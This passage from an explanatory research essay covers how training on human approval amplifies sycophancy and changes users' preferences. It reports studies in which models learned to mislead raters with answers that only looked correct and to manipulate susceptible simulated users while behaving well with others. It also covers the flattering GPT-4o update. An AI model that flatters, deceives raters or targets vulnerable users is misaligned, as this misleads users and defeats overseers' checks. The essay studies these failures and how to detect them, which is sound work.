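The same training can therefore remove the mistake or entrench it, depending on the sign of the score gap. The last column shows that a model that initially makes the mistake rarely is somewhat protected from entrenchment, because p(1 − p) is small.

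Under weak pressure, only the average scores matter, but under strong pressure a few answers with very high scores can reverse the effect of training. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while 90 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10 percent score 5. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.5, so at κ = 0.1 their share falls slightly, from 20 to 19 percent. At κ = 1 it rises to 59 percent, so a developer who tested only light training would wrongly conclude that training reduces agreement.

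Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to how raters judge *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. The relevant number is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), averaged over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, the number has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

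The learned reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. In log-odds, the nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even when they know that the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with thumbs-up data, but they have not tested this. Neither cause requires the raters' preferences to change. The theory treats those preferences as fixed, and training amplifies a bias the raters already had. If users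 of an agreeable model came to expect agreement, the log-odds would rise before the next round of training, but the theory leaves out this further effect.

To see how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken hint or an objection such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, so optimizing for predicted approval made the model more truthful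 on most of these prompts. Even so, one model that the researchers examined before and after full reinforcement learning became more sycophantic overall.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/κ) · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the Sydney example, λ is 1, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 20 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models no more sycophantic than the original, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The original 20 percent remains because the penalty only stops training from adding to it.

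The correction needs a detector to identify, during training, when an answer endorses a mistake, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers have not tested their exact formula, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made models less sycophantic. The correction also applies only where someone can say that the user is wrong. People who want praise for their poems, or want someone to take their side against their sister, usually haven't made a factual error that the detector could identify.

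### Experiments from 2024

In two earlier experiments, models learned to win approval by other means. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks within a few minutes. After RLHF, the raters approved more of the answers, including more of the wrong ones, although the answers were correct no more often. The raters wanted correct answers throughout, but they were misled when judging them because the model had become better at producing answers that looked correct.

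Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful or manipulative replies. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize them and treat them differently, while behaving well with everyone else. A check of average behaviour could easily miss this. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows what models can learn when susceptible users exist, but not how common those users are.

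### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, OpenAI described a similar failure in ChatGPT, a chatbot that 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

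According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

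The tests before release did not stop it. Scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A fault that raised approval would have counted as an improvement. The testers who had doubts were applying a standard that the training had not optimized, and their doubts were a more useful warning than the trial results.

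OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. As with clickbait, a longer horizon would discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could also create an incentive to influence users' preferences. Neither statement reports measurements of whether the update changed its users.

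### Advice that people rate highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how sycophantic advice affects people and how they rate it. They first tested 11 widely used models, which affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

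Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

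| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

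All of these effects were statistically significant. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic advice.

The amplification theory requires higher quality ratings like these, because a reward model fitted to them would score endorsement above criticism. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many were misled about what they were rating. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply reduced their trust in it but did not significantly reduce the effect of sycophancy on their judgment of the quarrel.

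The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate the effect of endorsement from that of criticism, and some of the one-point difference in the live chat may have come from critical replies that made people doubt themselves.

The participants' judgments did change, but only about one quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues measured them immediately afterwards. Someone who decides that they were right to miss a friend's wedding may still have the same view of what friends owe each other. In that case, they have accepted a one-sided account, and talking to the friend might undo it. A lasting change in their standards would affect how they judged the next quarrel, which the experiments did not test.

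### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns among users of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk: that an assistant might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make value judgments on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that should express the user's own values.

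Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, often because the assistant had confirmed a user's theory of persecution or special destiny. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had already adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they found signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me".

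To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Type of conversation | Thumbs-up rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Risk of distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | Higher |
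| Signs that the user made a value judgment or acted against their own values | Substantially lower |

People who had taken on a false belief apparently did not know it, so they approved, while people who regretted a message had noticed that something was wrong and withheld approval. The low ratings in the last row are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. Even so, the contrast suggests that ratings can reflect harm that users have recognized, but that harm they haven't recognized will not lower ratings and may even raise them.

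This evidence is observational. Users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The analysis also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone's standards changed. Among rated conversations, the risky patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the same subject areas. Users themselves may have changed, becoming more willing to confide in the assistant or ask its advice, but the trend could equally reflect new models or a different group of users leaving ratings.

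### How developers' other signals help

The same study contains evidence that a developer's reward model need not favour disempowering answers, even though users tend to rate them more highly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgment, and sampled 32 answers to each. They selected among these with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The prompts were artificial and the classification was noisy, but a reward model that reproduced the pattern in users' thumbs-up ratings would probably have raised that share.

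Approval is also informative. People can usually tell when code won't run or when an answer ignores their question, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's training also rewards correctness, safety and adherence to a written specification of how the model should behave. These signals can outweigh a bias toward agreement, as the primary signal did for GPT-4o until the April update.

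How much protection this gives depends on the weights, and a modest change in them can reverse the direction of training even if neither signal changes. Suppose that agreeing with the user lowers a response's score by one point on the main signal and raises it by two on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings 0.3, agreement lowers the overall score by 0.1, so training discourages it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, agreement raises the overall score by 0.2, so training encourages it.

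### What remains after the conversation

To learn whether a language model has changed people's views, researchers have to question those people after the conversation ends. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The survey came straight after the writing, so the shift may have been brief. Even a brief shift would matter for objective revision, because an overseer who drafts feedback with such an assistant could pass on some of its opinion as their own.

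Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which has the longest follow-up. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another experiment, an AI system raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

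The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Training a model on that feeling would therefore reward false claims along with true ones, another case of raters being misled.

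In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the policies. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by a follow-up about four and a half months later.

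One conversation can therefore leave a small change in people's political opinions that lasts for months, though about six sevenths of the initial effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI systems, but they did not test repeated conversations. They also instructed the systems to persuade, so the results measure how well a model can persuade when asked to. A model trained on approval would use this ability only if changing opinions, or seeming informative, earned better ratings.

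None of these studies trained a system on people's judgments and then measured how the system changed people's judgments. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), which Cheng and colleagues cite, describes research that did. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad overall, and their answers showed a slight bias toward sad. A neural network trained on those answers showed a stronger bias toward sad. New participants who saw the network's answers gradually began to call more of the groups sad. The network classified images rather than writing text, and this feedback loop occurred without anyone training the network to win approval.

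## Which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve

The people who came to see more sadness in faces had picked up a bias from the neural network, and few would defend that change. Other changes are welcome. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that brief conversations with an AI system weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People also change as they learn, recover from illness and grow older. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research showing that adolescents give extra weight to novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults increasingly value emotional stability and close relationships. An assistant that treated every change as damage would keep serving the preferences people had as teenagers after they had grown older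 and come to want different things.

The inaction baseline can show that a system changed someone's preferences, but not whether the change was bad. The obvious standard for judging the change is what the person wants, but the system has already altered that.

### When a person's possible selves disagree

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, and the assistant can't obey both.

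Conflicts of this kind can make a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is optimal with respect to every state the person could reach. A policy is optimal with respect to a state h if it has the highest expected total score when someone in state h scores every step, including steps at which the person would be in some other state. Bob's case is ambiguous because ordinary Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and conspiracist Bob would want it always to show them.

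More data about Bob would not settle which version of him the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how every version of him scores every action and exactly how he changes, and the two versions still disagree.

### Eight objectives

A designer who builds the system anyway has to decide which version of the person scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. In the table, rₜ(h) is short for R_h(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that someone in state h gives to step t. Σ adds up the H steps, and the system picks the policy with the highest expected total. Bob, the tired Diana and the clickbait reader appeared earlier. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one.

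| Objective | What the system maximizes | Rationale | Case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(hₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Given three or more steps, it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Σ rₜ(h_H) | People often judge best in hindsight | It turns Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(h₀) | Ignoring later changes should remove any reason to cause them | It makes Derek an unhappy poet |
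| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σₕ P(hₜ = h under inaction) · rₜ(h) | People should be able to change as they would have without the system | Derek again, because he would have kept his ambition |
| Constrained | Σ rₜ(hₜ), using only policies that leave the probabilities of h₀, h₁, … as they are under inaction | This rules out influence altogether | The trainer may never nudge Diana, even if she would be glad of it |
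| Myopic | rₜ(hₜ) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | It chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(h*) for one chosen state h* | One version of the person may simply be right | Someone has to choose h*, and choosing ambitious Derek still makes him unhappy |
| Pareto-efficient with unambiguous desirability | No single total (see below) | The system should leave no version of the person worse off | Tired Diana vetoes every nudge, so only inaction is left |

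The final-reward objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it scores the system by the preferences a person ends up with, which the system can change. If the system shows Bob one conspiracy theory, his changed preferences give that choice 100 points, compared with 10 from his original preferences if it does nothing. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to standard RLHF, where an answer can change raters' preferences before they rate it.

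The natural-shift objective uses the scores a person would have given had the system done nothing, an idea Carroll had earlier tried in a simulated recommender. It lets people mature at their own pace but assumes that pace is the best available. If someone would have stayed depressed without help, a therapy chatbot with this objective uses the scores they would have given while still depressed.

The natural choice of h* for the privileged objective is the person as they would be with full information and a calm, unbiased mind. Philosophers have proposed such ideal observers as a standard for ethics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that AI systems should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a person in this state and ask them, or calculate a correction for all their biases. A developer would have to guess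 what the ideal person would say.

The last objective works by comparison with inaction. Let V_h(π) be the expected total of policy π when someone in state h scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

V_h(π) ≥ V_h(inaction) for every reachable state h

Among the policies that pass, the system uses one that is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none. This can allow the system a good deal of influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

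Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the objective would probably recommend it in most real situations. This objection is slightly overstated, since Pareto efficiency excludes inaction whenever another policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. But such agreement may be rare, and rarer still for a powerful system, because it can produce more versions of the person and any of them can veto a policy. If the system could also turn Taylor into someone who loved indecision, neither career would pass.

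### The poet who hates poetry

A system that optimizes initial reward can still change a person, although this seems the safest of the simpler objectives because the system gains nothing when the person's later scores rise. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never tries. An AI assistant serving his initial preferences could motivate him to become one, and he would then find that he hates it.

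In the paper, unhappy Derek gives −10 to every step he spends as a poet. To complete the example, suppose that ambitious Derek gives each of those steps 10, and that both give 0 to a step without poetry. Encouragement in one step makes him a poet in the next, and without it he gives up and becomes ambitious again. Over ten steps, the totals are as follows.

| Who scores the steps | Encourage at every step | Encourage until the last step, then stop | Do nothing |
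|---|---|---|---|
| Derek as he was at the start | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Derek as he is at each step | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Derek as he is at the end | −90 | 90 | 0 |

The assistant should push Derek into poetry under the first row's objective, which serves his initial preferences. That objective therefore creates an influence incentive, though the change in his tastes is a side effect. Ambitious Derek cares about the poems, so the assistant would encourage him just as much if writing them didn't change his tastes. The objective ignores how he feels later, so the decision would be the same however miserable he became.

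The last row is odder because an assistant that serves final preferences makes him a poet for nine steps and then lets him quit. He ends up ambitious again and approves of those steps in hindsight. This matches the best policy the paper lists for final reward.

### Reward lock-in

The same objective can also keep a person's preferences from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. If the system did nothing, he would go back to his ordinary self, but as a conspiracy theorist he rates that outcome very low, so the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest anyway, it would draw him back in against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging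 those patterns, even though he might otherwise have come to question them.

A cooking game shows lock-in on a smaller scale. A person and a robot put onions into pots and deliver finished dishes. The person's taste h runs from 0, for someone who enjoys only delivering dishes, to 1, for someone who enjoys only handling onions. Each onion they handle moves h halfway to 1, and each dish they deliver moves it halfway to 0. Suppose a player with h = 0 is passing the onions and could help the team by dropping one into a pot, with almost no extra effort. That would move h to ½, and the player might then spend more time on onions, which has no value under their original taste. A robot that serves the original taste therefore has a reason to block the player's way to the onions. If it served real-time reward instead, it might block the way to the dishes, because each dish takes three onions, so someone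 who likes onions has more to enjoy than someone who likes deliveries.

Periodically relearning the person's preferences seems a natural solution, and it works in some cases. According to the paper, an assistant that replans at every step around Derek's current preferences stops encouraging him once he is unhappy. His relief is brief in the example above, because he recovers his ambition, the assistant starts again, and the cycle repeats. A feed that replans the same way returns to ordinary news once clickbait has disillusioned its reader. In both cases the changed person objects to what the system is doing.

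Each time the system asks Conspiracist Bob what he wants, he says more conspiracy theories, so the new objective is the same as the old one. The correction is zero, as it is at the editor's resting points. Re-learning helps only when the changed person would want something different from the old objective, so it helps least when the influence on that person has been most effective.

### Do earlier or later wishes have more authority?

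Philosophers argued about such conflicts long before AI systems could cause them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used the example of a young man who wants to be a poet to examine whether lost desires still count. If people's good consists in getting what they want, and it doesn't matter when they want it, then past desires should count alongside present and future ones. Some desires apply only if they last, such as a wish to swim this evening if one still feels like it. But the young man may want to be a poet whatever he comes to want later. If he then stops caring about poetry, it seems odd to tell him that he still has a reason to write some. So either the timing of a desire matters, or desires alone don't give people reasons.

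Parfit also describes a case that is hard for anyone who would ignore past desires. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later begs her not to. Many readers feel that she should refuse the older man's plea. A defender of present desires can reply that she is bound by her promise rather than by his past wish. On that view, an assistant should give real weight to Alice's first instruction, which she gave to guard against her later self, and much less to what she clicked on that year.

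Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns desires that shrink to fit what a person can get, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Elster calls these adaptive preferences, in a different sense from von Weizsäcker's. A policy that aims to satisfy people's wants assumes that those wants are independent evidence of what is good for them. But if someone wants little because they have had few options, their contentment is partly a product of the policy under review and can't justify it. Elster considers such a want suspect because it formed through a process the person neither noticed nor controlled, unlike the wants of someone who deliberately learns to want less. A feed that filters what people see could produce adaptive preferences, since a reader who never sees long articles may conclude that they are dull.

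Nearly everyone's wants adapt to circumstances, so adaptation alone is a poor reason to dismiss a preference. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love painting would be right to resent being told that her love of painting doesn't count. Elster distinguishes learning from mere adaptation by what happens when the lost option returns. If the fox who scorned the grapes he couldn't reach gets a ladder and starts wanting them, his contempt was only an adaptation. A person who has tried both ways of life and keeps the new preference has probably learned something. The test isn't perfect, since an addiction can also persist after the alternatives return.

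Both arguments assume that a person can compare the lives in question. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this is sometimes impossible in advance. People usually choose by estimating how good each outcome would be for them. But some experiences, such as having a first child, are impossible to imagine properly beforehand and may also change what a person cares about most. A would-be parent therefore doesn't know what the new life will be like, or whether to judge it by their present values or their future ones. Paul suggests that such a person can still choose rationally by deciding whether they want to discover who they will become.

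Paul objects to relying on people who have already made the choice, because they answer with their new values. Someone who wonders whether to become a vampire may find that every vampire recommends it, as one would expect if the bite replaced their standards. Conspiracist Bob's approval is weak evidence for the same reason. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses Paul's work to argue against anchoring people to their current values, since this could block experiences through which values change. That is a reason for a system to leave such choices open, but it doesn't entitle the system to make them, because Paul's chooser decides for herself.

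In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group that has to decide together. Each self has its own utilities, but a rational choice needs a single set, and no one self has the authority to overrule all the others. He therefore proposes choosing by a weighted average of their utilities.

What the system should do for Bob depends on which versions of him count and how much weight each gets. Suppose each version gets half the weight. If both versions count whatever the system does, showing conspiracy theories averages 0 per step (−100 from one and 100 from the other) and doing nothing averages −45 (10 and −100), so the system should convert him. If only versions that will actually exist count, doing nothing scores 10, because conspiracist Bob never comes into being. Converting him still averages 0,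 so the system should leave him alone. Pettigrew averages over selves a person has had or expects to have, which favours the second method. But even with that method, converting him scores higher if ordinary Bob's share of the weight falls below 45 percent. If weights depended on how long each self lasts, a system might therefore be able to justify converting him by making the new self last longer.

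Averaging a person's preferences over time also requires a common scale, which is what made real-time reward so easy to exploit. One argument for averaging is that people already compare the interests of their present and future selves, for instance when they accept a dull year of training to be better off at forty. But these comparisons are rough, and a system that optimized the average would magnify any error in the scale.

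### Preferences about how to change

A person may have preferences about which preferences to have and how they should change. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish that he didn't. If such *meta-preferences* are steadier than the preferences they concern, they might settle conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people score what the system does but can't directly score a change from one state to another. Adding such scores would let Diana say that she wants to become someone who exercises, even if she resents each nudge.

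Kanwal and Tran take the term from a 2022 paper by Franklin, Ashton and colleagues and use it for limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve a person's well-being. They propose five:

- *Inner coherence.* The system should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another beyond a fixed tolerance.
- *Reflective endorsement.* The person, judging from their final state, should not be more than slightly dissatisfied with how things went.
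- *Bounded influence.* At each step, the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline must stay below a limit δ, and the sum of these distances must stay below a budget B.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The person's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences should not grow on average.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

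The epistemic integrity test can separate two cases that scores alone could not. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist gives him false beliefs, while nudging Diana to exercise need not mislead her. The reflective endorsement test does not protect Bob, because his final self is delighted. A feed that gave someone a taste for violent films without telling them anything false could pass both tests, and only the limits δ and B would then restrict it. Kanwal and Tran do not specify how large these limits should be. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with inaction, and they concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing path includes addiction or violence.

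Meta-preferences can change too. A convert, for example, often wants to stay converted. Abstract values may shift more slowly than tastes, and Kanwal and Tran cite research that finds them relatively persistent, but slow change adds up if an assistant accompanies someone for decades. Asking people about their meta-preferences can also shape their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A question about whom one would like to become leaves even more room for framing.

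### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge a change in preferences by how it happened, whatever its result. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, which means they shouldn't simply keep people's values as they are. She suggests judging legitimacy by self-determination, meaning that the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who goes to the opera for a season because she suspects she is missing something meets this standard, but someone whose employer drills a love of the company into him while cutting him off from his friends does not.

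Judging a preference change by whether the person controlled it avoids having to decide whether opera is worth loving. But self-determination is a matter of degree, and users of most recommenders are free to leave but seldom choose how their preferences change. Control over each step may be too weak a test. The reader who moved from long articles to short clips approved every change and could have stopped at any time, yet would have refused the final feed at the outset. The test may be too strong in other cases, because some people want to be held to an earlier decision. A patient who tells a clinic to ignore her pleas for a drink has given up the power to change course, yet many would call that her most self-determined act. A fuller test would also have to consider what people can foresee and agree to in advance.

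Some researchers would stop using preferences as the main target. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that what users prefer in the moment is a poor guide to what benefits them, and that developers should weigh long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency. This would count against an assistant that left its users satisfied but lonely. Someone would still have to choose h*, because weighing these effects requires deciding how much loneliness a given amount of satisfaction is worth.

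*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in them. Roles supply some of the information that the scores leave out. People who hire a personal trainer expect to hear things they don't want to hear, so a system in that role may nudge Diana. A system that runs a news feed must not convert Bob, because people don't open a news feed to have their view of the world replaced. The standards for a general-purpose assistant are less settled, since the same system may act as tutor, confidant and shopping guide within an hour. AI systems can also influence the negotiators' views, but the negotiators at least check one another, and a system would have to shift many of them to change the standard, whereas a personalized objective changes as soon as one user does.

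## Detecting and limiting shifts in the overseer's judgment

Anyone who revises an AI system's objective needs to know whether the overseers' judgment has changed since the last revision, whichever preferences the system ought to serve. Approval ratings alone cannot show this. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of a chatbot's answers in January and 80 percent in December. The answers may have improved, or the users may now approve of answers they would have rejected in January. More ratings from the same users would make the 80 percent figure more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

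### Comparing exposed and unexposed judges

One way to separate these explanations is to show the December answers to people who resemble the users but have never used the chatbot. Let A(h, y) be the share of answers y that people in state h approve of, with h₀ and y₀ for January and h₁ and y₁ for December. The rise in approval has two parts:

A(h₁, y₁) − A(h₀, y₀) = [A(h₀, y₁) − A(h₀, y₀)] + [A(h₁, y₁) − A(h₀, y₁)]

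The left bracket measures how much the answers improved by the January standard, and the right bracket measures how much the users' judgment shifted. Both contain A(h₀, y₁), the approval that the January users would have given the December answers. The users can no longer supply this number, so the unexposed panel rates the December answers in their place.

| Panel's approval of the December answers | Improvement in the answers | Shift in the users' judgment |
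|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 50% | −10 points | 30 points |

In the last row, the answers got worse by the January standard while users' approval rose. Google's ad team used the same logic when it compared long-exposed users with newcomers who saw identical pages.

This method needs far more people to detect a small shift than a large one. If each person makes one judgment, a standard calculation shows that about 80 people in each group are enough for a good chance of detecting the difference between 80 and 60 percent. Detecting the difference between 62 and 60 percent takes more than 9,000 in each group. A gradual drift could therefore continue through many revisions before a panel of ordinary size detected it.

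### When the comparison misleads

The panel has to match the users in everything except exposure to the system. People who have chosen to avoid a chatbot probably differ from people who use it daily, so the safest method is to decide at random, before the system goes into use, who will get access to it. Rating the system's answers also exposes panelists to it, so the panel becomes less useful as they do more of it. A developer can recruit new panelists for each round to avoid this.

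Stopping exposure from spreading is harder, because panelists talk to users and read what they write. Suppose the answers haven't improved, so a truly unexposed panel would still approve of 60 percent of them. If the panelists have moved halfway to the users' new standard, they approve of 70 percent, and the developer credits the system with a ten-point improvement. If they have moved all the way, the developer finds no shift, so the comparison is least likely to reveal a shift that has reached everyone.

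A developer who compares users' approval with that of an outside panel may mistake learning for distorted judgment. Suppose a medical chatbot has taught its users that antibiotics don't cure colds. They now approve of answers that advise rest, while panelists who expect a prescription do not. The users approve of 80 percent of the answers and the panel approves of 60 percent, but the users are the better judges. The developer could give the panelists the same facts from an independent source and ask them again. If their approval rises to 80 percent, knowledge probably explains the gap. If it stays at 60, those facts don't explain it, although the users may have learned something from experience that a briefing can't convey.

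### How much judgments vary on their own

People also change their answers when no system is influencing them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with moral judgments. Participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes.

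Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognize them. These six ranged in difficulty from the easiest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where the features split four against four. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the researchers analyzed the 404 who completed at least three sessions, typically about two days apart.

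When people answered the same comparison repeatedly, 6 to 20 percent of their answers, on average, differed from their more usual choice. Answers changed more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. A rough calculation, which assumes that everyone is equally changeable and that each departure from the usual choice is independent, implies that two answers from the same person to the same question would disagree 11 to 32 percent of the time. One reversed answer is therefore weak evidence that an overseer's preferences have shifted.

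Averaging over many people removes some of this noise but not all of it. Suppose 80 percent of people favour giving a kidney to one of two patients. If everyone departs from their usual choice 6 percent of the time, about 76 percent of the answers will favour that patient. If tiredness or boredom raises the rate to 20 percent, the figure falls to 68 percent. The group appears to have shifted by eight points, although nobody has changed their mind.

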